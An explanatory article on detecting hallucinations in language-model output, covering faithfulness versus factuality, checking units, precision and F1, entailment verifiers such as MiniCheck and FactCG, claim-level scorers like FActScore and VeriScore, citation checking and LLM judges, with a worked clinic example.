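# Detecting hallucinations in generated text with auxiliary models

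## What counts as a hallucination, and what a detector checks

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement in generated text that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and spread to summarisation and then to chatbots. It is still in common use, although some computer scientists dislike it because it suggests that software perceives things.

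Hallucination detection is the task of finding such statements. The *generator* is the model that writes the text. The *detector*, a second (auxiliary) model or a system built on one, checks the text against *evidence* and flags errors. The evidence can be a source document that the user supplied, documents that a search system retrieved, or general knowledge of the world.

People can do this checking without a second model, and researchers who build test sets still rely on them, but the work is slow. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from summaries. Finding the relevant passage in the source took the most time, so the team added a tool to highlight it. Specialists also miss errors. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose hard cases, summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed,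 and gave them to 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement could be as low as zero, the level expected by chance, and it rose only after they discussed their disagreements. Ordinary readers are even less likely to notice errors, because a generator writes them as fluently as everything else. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) write that fluent errors are so troublesome because users cannot tell that the content is wrong.

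Citations offer an unusually clean measure of how common hallucination is, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and the journal archive PubMed Central. They estimated that 146,932 non-existent citations entered those collections in 2025. They looked up each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, used a language model to clean up the failures, and searched for the remainder on Google Scholar. Some references fail such a search for other reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure journal, so the team took the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess. This method gives an estimate for the whole body of papers but does not identify which citations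 were invented. The monthly estimates run only to August 2025, so the figure for the year assumes that the trend held until December.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, withdrew its earlier figure of 17.0% for citations that could not be resolved, because errors in reading references out of PDF files look just like invented references.

When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, they found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained after peer review. They regard invented titles as the most detectable form of hallucination. A real citation attached to a claim that the cited work never makes is harder to find, and so is a wrong sentence in ordinary prose, because there is no index to check it against.

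### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

Such a sentence can be wrong in two senses. A *faithfulness hallucination* is content that the supplied source contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true. A *factuality hallucination* is content that is false about the world, whatever the source contains. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) uses the same terms, but also counts failures to follow the user's instructions and contradictions within the answer as faithfulness hallucinations. Work on checking summaries generally uses the narrower definition of faithfulness given here.

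The two definitions can classify the same answer differently. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. This answer is true but contradicts the passage, so a researcher who works on summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who works on open-ended question answering might not.

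Under either definition, evidence can support a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how the field tests its detectors, sets out these three relations. A statement counts as supported if it paraphrases the evidence or if a reader can infer it from the evidence. Older papers distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material that is not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied these terms to news summaries.

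An invented example shows the relations at work. Suppose the source reads:

> The clinic treated 214 patients in March. Twelve were readmitted.

and the generator writes:

> The clinic, in Leeds, treated 241 patients in March, and few were readmitted.

| Part of the generated text | Relation to the source | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "treated … patients in March" | Supported | Yes, if the source is right |
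| "241" | Contradicted (the source gives 214) | No, unless the source has the wrong figure |
| "in Leeds" | Undetermined | Possibly |
| "few were readmitted" | A matter of judgement (12 of 214, or 5.6%) | Depends on what counts as few |

Anyone can check "241" by comparing the two texts. Researchers disagree about "in Leeds" because they disagree on whether an undetermined statement is a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues count any stretch of text that the source does not support, including "in Leeds". Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false by the chosen standard of truth, and would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown. A detector that flagged "in Leeds" could therefore be scored as correct under the first definition but wrong under the second.

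"Few" is awkward for a different reason, which is that it has more than one reading. If it means a small share, 5.6% probably qualifies, but if it means fewer than a clinic of this kind should expect, the source doesn't give enough information to judge. Ding and colleagues label sentences "Ambiguous" when different readings lead to different verdicts. Such borderline cases also lower agreement between people. Bao and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.748, where 1 is perfect, on the clearly consistent and clearly unacceptable classes, and 0.58 in a three-way scheme that added "questionable" cases.

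### Two hard cases: true additions and misleading omissions

If the clinic really is in Leeds, the generator has added a true statement that the source lacks. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, a model summarising a news article about the race for London mayor correctly supplied the year of the election, "2016", which the article never gave. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to allow such additions, and argued for allowing those that are true and improve the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they studied were erroneous, which is some reason to be suspicious of such additions. Those summarisers date from 2020 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

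Ding and colleagues handle true additions with a separate class. Write *D* for the source document, *E* for outside knowledge, *s* for the sentence under test, and ⊨ for "logically implies". Their main classes are then:

- **Supported:** *D* ⊨ *s*. (They split this class according to whether the source states the content explicitly.)
- **Contradicting:** *D* ⊨ not-*s*.
- **Out-Dependent:** *D* implies neither *s* nor not-*s*, but *D* and *E* together imply *s*.
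- **Fabricated:** *D* implies neither, and adding *E* does not yield *s*.

Their example of the Out-Dependent class comes from golf. The source mentions a player who wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golfer would recognize this as a paraphrase, but it looks unsupported to someone who does not follow the sport. Similarly, "in Leeds" is Out-Dependent if a reliable directory lists the clinic there and Fabricated if no source does. Averaged over the models tested, about 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent. For comparison, about 6% of the sentences from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were hallucinations. How a test treats Out-Dependent sentences can therefore affect a detector's score as much as the plain errors do.

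The other hard case is a misleading omission. If the generator had written only "The clinic treated 214 patients in March", the source would support every word, but in a report on the quality of care, leaving out the readmissions could still give readers a false picture. The definitions above do not cover omissions because they compare each generated statement with the evidence without checking whether the text includes every important part of that evidence. Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude omissions from their labels. A detector that marks words also has no way to mark missing ones.

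### The unit of checking

A detector also needs a unit to pass judgement on, and five are in common use. For the clinic text they work as follows.

- **Response:** one verdict for the whole output. Here it would be "contains a hallucination".
- **Sentence:** one verdict for each sentence. The example has only one, so the result is the same.
- **Claim:** one verdict for each statement that can be checked on its own. The text yields three: the clinic is in Leeds, the clinic treated 241 patients in March, and few of them were readmitted.
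- **Span:** a continuous stretch of text, marked by its start and end, such as "in Leeds" or "241".
- **Token:** one label for each word or piece of a word, usually 0 for supported and 1 for hallucinated. Neighbouring tokens labelled 1 form a span.

Labels on small units of text can be combined into labels on larger ones. Usually, a sentence is labeled as containing a hallucination if any of its tokens is, and a response if any of its sentences is. When labels have degrees of severity, the larger unit can take the most severe label within it, which is how Bao and colleagues turned labels on spans into labels on summaries.

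A response-level label cannot be converted into word-level labels, because it does not record where the error is. The generated sentence has 13 words, so if a detector reports only that it contains an error, any of the 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 non-empty sets of those words could be the wrong ones. The exception is a response with no hallucination, because none of its words can be hallucinated either. Belikova and Rykov note that a system needs an additional stage to locate the error in a flagged response.

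Claims fit into this ladder less neatly than the other units. A claim restates the text, so it may combine words from several places, and someone has to decide how finely to divide the text into claims. That decision affects the error rate. If "in Leeds" and "241" count as errors and "few" is accepted, two of the three claims above are wrong. If the middle claim is split into "the clinic treated patients in March" and "the number of patients was 241", two of four are wrong, and the error rate drops from 67% to 50% even though the text hasn't changed.

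### Precision, recall and F1

Whatever unit of text it checks, a detector can err by flagging something sound (a false alarm) or passing something wrong (a miss). Three numbers summarise its performance.

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).
- **Recall** is the share of errors that the detector flags: hits ÷ (hits + misses).
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

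Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference-checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which they had found by hand to be invented or otherwise faulty. One tool, RefChecker, flagged 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 sound references. Its precision is therefore 32 ÷ 68 = 0.47, and its recall is 32 ÷ 33 = 0.97. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.63, while their ordinary average would be 0.72. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower number, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision simply by flagging more.

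Another tool in the same test, HalluCiteChecker, had 18 hits, 20 false alarms and 15 misses. Its precision is also 0.47, but its recall is 0.55 and its F1 is 0.51. Flagging all 104 references would give a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.48. A middling F1 can therefore mean very little, so it helps to compare it with the F1 from flagging everything in the same data.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more when most items are sound. A tool that flagged nothing here would judge 71 of the 104 references correctly, or 68%, compared with RefChecker's 64%. The test is a poor basis for ranking the tools because it is small and 26 of the 33 faulty references come from a single document. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark, or labelled test set.

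### Detectors that see only text, and detectors that need a model's internals

Finally, detectors differ in how much access to the generator they need. Belikova and Rykov divide them into two families. *Black-box* detectors use only text: the generator's input, its output and any evidence. They can therefore check a commercial model whose workings are secret, though they may need extra model calls, document searches or repeated answers from the generator. Many compare the output with evidence. Others use no evidence and instead ask the generator the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. Agreement is only an indirect sign of truth, since a generator could wrongly put the clinic in Leeds every time.

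*White-box* detectors use signals from inside a model as it processes the text. These include the probability it gave each token, its attention patterns (how strongly it drew on each earlier token) and its hidden states (the lists of numbers computed at each layer). In some systems the auxiliary model is just a small classifier trained on hidden states. Such signals can reveal errors that the text alone does not show. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and a detector fitted to one model, or even to one layer of it, often does not work on another. When the generator is closed, some white-box methods pass its text through a separate open model and read the signals there. Belikova and Rykov ask researchers to report this substitution openly, because the second model's signals are not equivalent to the generator's own.

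## Checking claims against a source with trained verifiers

When a source is available, a detector can check the generated text against it claim by claim. Many detectors do this with a *verifier*, a model trained to label whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Verifiers developed from research on *textual entailment*, also called natural language inference. In that task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. When the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and undetermined.

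"Follows from" is looser here than in formal logic. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) count a claim as grounded in a document if an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. Such a reader would do simple arithmetic and accept a paraphrase.

### From entailment to a verdict

A detector built on entailment works in four steps:

1. Pair the source with one claim from the generated text.
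2. Run the verifier on the pair to get a probability that the source supports the claim.
3. Compare the probability with a threshold. Claims above it pass, and the detector flags the rest.
4. Combine the verdicts on the claims into a result for the whole text.

For the clinic text, a verifier might return the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Probability of support | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.8 |
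|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is in Leeds | 0.06 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The clinic treated 241 patients in March | 0.03 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Few of them were readmitted | 0.70 | Supported | Unsupported |

If the detector flags any text with at least one failed claim, it flags this one at either threshold. If it instead reports the share of claims that pass, the score is one in three at the lower threshold and zero at the higher one.

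Most of the verifiers discussed here merge contradiction and neutral into a single "unsupported" class, so "Leeds" and "241" get the same verdict although the source contradicts only "241". *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced one of the most widely compared verifiers, explains that it merges them because contradictions are rare in its test data. Merging the classes also means adopting the stricter definition of hallucination, which includes statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A user who wants to allow true additions therefore needs a further check against outside knowledge.

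The MiniCheck team used a threshold of 0.5 on every test set, because a user with a new task may have no labelled examples to tune on. Lei and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each test set and report that a single threshold gave different results. Scores obtained with tuned thresholds therefore show how well a verifier can perform when the user already has labelled examples of the task.

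### Why sentence pairs worked better than whole documents

Early attempts to reuse entailment models as hallucination detectors worked poorly. One group got 52% accuracy on a two-way choice, barely above chance. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to a mismatch in length. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents. In one example from the paper, a model gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

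Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and score every pair. For that example the probabilities of entailment were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

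For each summary sentence, the simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in that sentence's column, which is the best support from any document sentence. It then averages the three scores to get 0.67. Without its third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that takes in the whole spread of scores in each column, so that one freak value matters less. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of labelled summaries, against 72.1% for the simpler version and 61.3% for an entailment model applied to whole documents. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the supported items that a detector passes and the unsupported items that it flags. A detector that gives every item the same verdict scores 50%.)

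The method has two weaknesses. First, averaging can hide a single error in a long text. Nine sentences scoring 0.98 and one scoring 0.04 average 0.89. Second, a sentence that combines information from two places in the source may not match either. "Twelve of the 214 patients treated in March were readmitted" is a faithful summary of the clinic's record, but the first source sentence does not mention readmissions and the second does not give the total. Laban and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried comparing each summary sentence with two document sentences at a time. The score rose only slightly, to 74.7%, so the problem was either uncommon in their news summaries or too hard for the entailment models even when they were given both sentences.

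### Better training data

Later teams trained verifiers on longer evidence. AlignScore (2023) converted data from seven existing language tasks into a common format of evidence and claim. For instance, a question and its answer can become a claim, with the passage containing the answer as evidence. This produced 4.7 million training examples for a model with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards.

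MiniCheck argued that the existing data didn't capture what makes verification difficult. A generated sentence often contains several facts, and a verifier has to check all of them, sometimes by combining separate parts of the source. In one of the paper's examples, a summary of an interview reports that airlines blame the weather and labour problems for their troubles "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour and accepted the weather explanation. Most of the sentence is correct, and a verifier can find the error only by comparing what two of the speakers said.

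Real errors of this kind are expensive to collect and label, so the team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write artificial ones. A claim about the clinic can illustrate the procedure: "Fewer than one in ten of the clinic's March patients were readmitted."

1. A language model splits the claim into separate facts. Here there is only one.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, such as "The clinic treated 214 patients in March" and "Twelve of the March patients were readmitted."
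3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes both sentences. The passage and the claim form a *supported* example.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage that leaves out one of the two, say the total of 214. Twelve readmissions out of an unknown number could be any share, so the passage no longer supports the claim.
5. GPT-4 checks that the remaining information does not support the fact by some other route. If it does not, the new passage and the claim form an *unsupported* example.

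The claim is identical in both examples, so a verifier cannot learn to spot unsupported claims by their style and has to use the passage. A second procedure starts from human-written documents, deletes sentences one at a time, and has GPT-4 judge which facts in a summary the document still supports after each deletion.

The two procedures gave 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. The best of the resulting verifiers has 770 million parameters and a balanced accuracy of 74.7% across ten test sets, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. The same base model trained on ANLI alone, with over four times as many examples, reached 61.4%, which is good evidence that the kind of training data matters more than the amount. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

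#### Claims that need several steps

Lei and colleagues found that MiniCheck's manufactured claims were still simpler than real ones. They used a language model to turn each document into a *context graph*, in which the points are people, places and things, and the links are relations between them. They counted how many connected links were needed to check each claim. One link was enough for 71% of the MiniCheck claims they examined, which all came from the second procedure, and for 43% to 51% of real generated claims, depending on the task.

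To close this gap, they drew chains of three or four links from the graphs and had a language model write a claim covering each whole chain. To make an unsupported example, the language model removed one of the links from the document. The deletion determines the label, so no model has to judge whether the claim is supported, but the label would be wrong if the document mentioned the link a second time and the deletion missed it. They also converted existing multi-step questions and answers into claims.

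These additions to the MiniCheck data raised balanced accuracy by one to three points, depending on the base model. The best version of FactCG scored 77.2% on eleven test sets, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o, which had helped generate FactCG's training data. Lei and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

A second experiment in the same paper tested whether verifiers rely on the evidence. The team took claims that need at least two sentences of evidence, deleted a necessary sentence from the source, and ran the verifiers again. A verifier that relies on the evidence should change its verdict from supported to unsupported. AlignScore did so for 18% of the claims it had first judged supported, versions of MiniCheck for 34% to 38%, and versions of FactCG for 45% to 54%. Some documents may have contained other evidence that the annotators overlooked,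 but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Verifiers often pass a claim because it resembles the source in topic and wording. This is a serious weakness in a hallucination detector, because a generator that fills a gap in its source with a plausible detail produces a claim that resembles the source but isn't supported by it.

#### Reasoning before the verdict

The verifiers described so far return only a number. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a larger one, ClearCheck, that can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It has 8 billion parameters and learned from answers and reasoning written by a model about fifty times its size.

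The team built multi-step claims by chaining Wikipedia articles. For example, a language model extracts the fact that computers execute programs from the article on computers, generates the question "What is a program?", and finds the answer in another article. After several rounds, it combines the facts into one claim. The team made unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or by altering a detail in the claim, like the change from "214" to "241" in the clinic text.

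Seo and colleagues measured the results with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Adding the multi-step data raised the score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, a test set with complex material such as financial tables, and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The gain on ordinary summaries and answers was only 0.3 points. ClearCheck scored equally well when it gave its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning. The improvement came from the training examples, and the main benefit of the written reasoning was that a person could check it for mistakes.

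### Accuracy and cost on twelve tasks

These results come from different test sets and measures, so they can't be used to rank the verifiers. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the main verifiers and several general language models on the same twelve tasks, which include summaries of news and meetings, answers based on retrieved documents, and multi-step claims. They used a version of the data that Seo and colleagues had cleaned by removing the ambiguous items they found and correcting wrong labels. FaithLens is their own verifier, which also writes explanations.

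| Detector | Parameters | Training examples | Average macro-F1 | Spread across tasks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 | 12.0 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 | 7.0 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 | 6.6 |
| MiniCheck (larger version) | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not public | General model | 86.1 | 5.9 |
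| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | 4.6 |

The 0.3-point difference between FaithLens and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, is too small to rank them, because with roughly 1,200 test items, chance alone can easily move a score by a point. Checking 1,200 samples cost $15.3 with GPT-5.2 but only $0.1 with FaithLens. The FaithLens figure assumes a rented processor at $0.80 an hour, and someone who checks a few documents a day would pay more per document because the processor would often be idle. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with publicly available weights, cost $1.2 when it reasoned before answering and scored 84.4, slightly below the other two. The general models in the comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

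The smaller verifiers' ranking is less stable than it looks in the table. In Seo and colleagues' own test, ClearCheck scored 2.6 points higher than the larger MiniCheck, but in the table it scores 0.6 points lower. One likely reason is that the twelve tasks leave out CoverBench, where ClearCheck had its biggest advantage. Averages also hide uneven performance across tasks. AlignScore reached 92.2 on a set of statements taken from chains of reasoning, level with FaithLens, but only 45.7 on one set of news summaries, where FaithLens reached 84.9. Anyone choosing a verifier should look for results on material similar to their own.

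### When there is no source

Often a user asks a chatbot a question without supplying any document. The detector must then find its own evidence, and a verifier becomes the last stage of a longer process:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for evidence about it.
4. Run the verifier on the evidence and the claim.

The second step, *decontextualisation*, is necessary because a search for "the clinic treated 241 patients in March" could return any clinic in any year. If an earlier sentence named the clinic and the year, the rewritten claim should include both. Adding context can also spread errors. "Few were readmitted" might become "Few of the 241 patients whom the Leeds clinic treated in March were readmitted". If the number or the city is wrong, a strict verifier would reject the whole claim, although the part about readmissions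 has not changed.

Three scoring systems made this process standard. The first, *FActScore* (2023), splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain a single piece of information, and checks them against a chosen knowledge source. Its main test was biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. The score of a response is

> number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts in the response

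and the score of a generator is the average over the prompts that it answers. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) sets out, the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, that the knowledge source does not contradict itself, and that all facts are equally important. Under the last assumption, a wrong cause of death costs a biography no more than a wrong middle name.

The second system, SAFE, replaces the fixed source with the web. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a language model splits the response into facts, sends a Google query for each one, and reasons about the results. The choice of evidence affects the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money and compared the resulting counts of supported and unsupported facts with those from the original system. The correlation was 0.93 for supported facts but only 0.82 for unsupported ones,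 probably because a true but obscure fact looks unsupported when Wikipedia does not mention it.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both systems treat every statement as something evidence could confirm or refute, even though advice, opinions and hypothetical examples can't be checked this way. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state with all the details of time, place and relation needed to identify it.

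VeriScore also deals with a loophole in FActScore, which measures precision alone, so that a generator can score well by writing very little. *S* is the number of supported claims in a response, *A* the number of claims extracted from it, and *K* the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Then:

- precision *P* = *S* ÷ *A*
- recall *R* = *S* ÷ *K*, with a maximum of 1
- score = the F1 of *P* and *R*

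Suppose *K* is 10. A response with only one claim, which is supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, and scores 0.18. A response with 12 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.8, and scores 0.73. Recall here measures how much correct material the response contains, unlike the recall of a detector.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of long answers, ran VeriScore with GPT-5 and set *K* to the median number of supported claims across the responses of all the models compared. A model's score therefore depends partly on the other models in the comparison. Adding several models that write long answers can raise *K* and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers haven't changed.

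Checking each claim separately takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* cites FActScore's biographies, which are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 atomic facts. With five documents to check for each fact, one biography needs 130 to 205 runs of the verifier. The number of claims also makes an all-or-nothing verdict unreliable. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 79% of flawless texts that contain 30 claims. The share of supported claims is more informative for texts of this length.

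### How the splitting rule changes the score

In the earlier example, splitting one of the clinic claims in two changed the error rate. The table below compares four splitting rules on the same text, with the same evidence and verdicts. "In Leeds" and "241" fail under every rule, and "few" passes wherever the rule keeps it as a separate claim.

| Splitting rule | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
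| Keep the sentence whole | The full sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| One claim for each statement | In Leeds; treated 241 patients in March; few readmitted | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| As above, but drop vague claims | In Leeds; treated 241 patients in March | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| One claim for each detail | Treated patients; did so in March; the number was 241; in Leeds; some patients readmitted; few readmitted | 4 of 6 | 67% |

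The finest split gives the highest score because it separates out details that are almost certain to be true. A generator could also raise its score by padding an answer with obvious facts. Belikova and Rykov point out that the splitting rule determines both which statements the verifier checks and the number the total is divided by, so scores from different rules are not interchangeable. A poor score can also reflect bad splitting, bad verification or both. They suggest converting the verdicts on claims back into verdicts on sentences when comparing systems. This gives every system the same denominator but loses some detail about where the errors are.

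Splitting sentences into separate facts does little to help a verifier that already has its evidence. The MiniCheck team split the sentences in their test sets, which typically contained two to four facts, and flagged a sentence if any of its facts failed. GPT-4 improved by 0.3 points, the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4, and some older verifiers improved while others got worse. Checking the facts separately took two to four times as much computation. Si and colleagues repeated the experiment on the twelve tasks with newer models, and no average changed by more than half a point. Rewriting claims to stand alone made even less difference in their test.

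Those test items were mostly single sentences with the right document already attached. Splitting a sentence into separate facts is still useful when the detector must search for evidence, because one query rarely covers four facts, and when a user needs to know which part of the sentence is wrong. For a short text with a known source, checking whole sentences is usually just as accurate and takes considerably less computation.

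### Checking citations

Citation checking puts these methods to practical use. It involves determining whether the cited work exists and, separately, whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

The first question, whether a cited source exists, needs an index and some way to cope with misprints, but no verifier. Courts need such checks. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database that now lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free service compares citations with more than 18 million on record and flags those it cannot find. Hicks says the service does not check whether a case supports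 the lawyer's point, and she recommends reading the case carefully to establish that.

That second question is one of entailment, where the cited work is the source and the citing sentence is the claim. Suppose the sentence about the clinic cites the clinic's annual report. A lookup would pass the citation because the report exists, but a verifier that compared the sentence with the report would flag "241".

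Two of the twelve tasks in Si and colleagues' comparison are close to this problem. One is to check sentences from AI search engines' answers against web pages, and the other is to check Wikipedia statements against the pages they cite. On the first, AlignScore had a macro-F1 of 79.8, the larger MiniCheck 85.6 and FaithLens 89.4. On the second, they scored 67.3, 85.9 and 85.6 respectively. The better verifiers are accurate enough to pick out citations for a person to read, but they make too many mistakes to replace human checking.

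Court opinions are also harder to check claims against than web pages. They are long, and verifiers such as FactCG split a long document into pieces of a few hundred words, score the claim against each piece, and keep the highest score. A claim that depends on two distant passages may fail even though the opinion supports it. A claim that the court rejected may pass because it closely matches a passage in which the judge summarises the losing side's argument.

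Some tools now attempt both checks. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a program that extracts the citations from a legal document and uses language models to check that each one is authentic and supports the text. The developers tried it on 26 court filings, which took about eight minutes each. The announcement gives no accuracy figure. All 26 filings were known to contain false citations, so the trial could not measure how often the tool would flag a filing that had none.

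A citation can pass both checks and still mislead. Hicks lists a further type of error, in which the cited case is real and supports the point, but a higher court has since overturned it. Lawyers look for overturned cases with a *citator*, a database that tracks how later decisions have treated each case. An entailment model cannot detect them, because it measures only whether the claim agrees with the source.

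## Asking a general language model to judge

Instead of training a verifier for one task, developers can instruct a general language model to check the text. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of judges on chains of reasoning, credits Zheng and colleagues with establishing the method in 2023, when they showed that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot conversations correlated well with people's preferences. Whether a model can judge an answer's accuracy is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

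A judge needs no training examples, and its user can change the definition of an error by editing a sentence in its prompt. However, edits made for other reasons can also change the verdicts.

### The prompt and the reply

A judge's prompt usually has four parts: the source, the text to check, a definition of an error, and a format for the answer. A short one for the clinic text could be:

> Check the text against the source. Split the text into claims. For each claim, copy the relevant passage from the source, then label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not in source". Use only the source, even if you know more about the subject. Give one line of JSON for each claim.
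>
> Source: The clinic treated 214 patients in March. Twelve were readmitted.
>
> Text: The clinic, in Leeds, treated 241 patients in March, and few were readmitted.

JSON is a data format that other programs can read. A plausible reply is:

```
{"claim": "The clinic is in Leeds", "passage": null, "label": "not in source"}
{"claim": "The clinic treated 241 patients in March", "passage": "The clinic treated 214 patients in March.", "label": "contradicted"}
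{"claim": "Few were readmitted", "passage": "Twelve were readmitted.", "label": "supported"}
```

A short program then collects the labels. This step can fail because some models add commentary or invent a label not on the list. The user then has to decide whether to run the judge again or record no verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tried 37 models with five judge prompts each, therefore assessed both whether the output was well formatted and whether it matched human judgement.

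The user also needs a rule for turning labels into a score. *HalluScan* (2026) subtracts the share of claims that the judge finds supported from 1, which gives the clinic text a hallucination score of 0.67. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, described below, is stricter and fails a whole response for one unsupported claim.

The instruction to use only the source is meant to stop a judge from accepting "in Leeds" because of information about the clinic in its training data, but judges do not always follow it. The order of the fields can also matter. A language model writes from left to right, so its label can depend on a passage it copied first but not on a reason it writes afterwards.

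### Combining several verdicts

Many users run several judges, or one judge several times, and combine the results. How they combine them affects how many errors they miss and how many sound claims they wrongly flag. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and their mistakes are independent. If a claim is flagged when any judge objects, the group misses 2.7% of errors but wrongly flags 27.1% of sound claims. If all three must object, it misses 65.7% of errors and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound claims.

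| Rule | Errors missed | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 30% | 10% |
| Flag if any of the three flags | 3% | 27% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 22% | 3% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 66% | 0.1% |

Real judges do worse than this, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Repeated runs of a single judge are even less independent. They reduce the effect of random variation, but they don't correct a misreading that the judge makes consistently.

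### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) measures how much this reasoning helps a judge. Each judge received a question, the evidence and a response, and had to list the incorrect spans, keeping each as short as possible. Huang and Lane tested this with and without reasoning on six kinds of task, including summaries, translations and biographies. The scores below are F1 over the words that each judge marked, averaged over the six tasks.

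| Judge | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 | 0.446 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.383 | 0.425 | 0.435 |

GPT-5-mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the other two are small models with public weights. Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored higher than GPT-5-mini without reasoning. The OLMo row compares two separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

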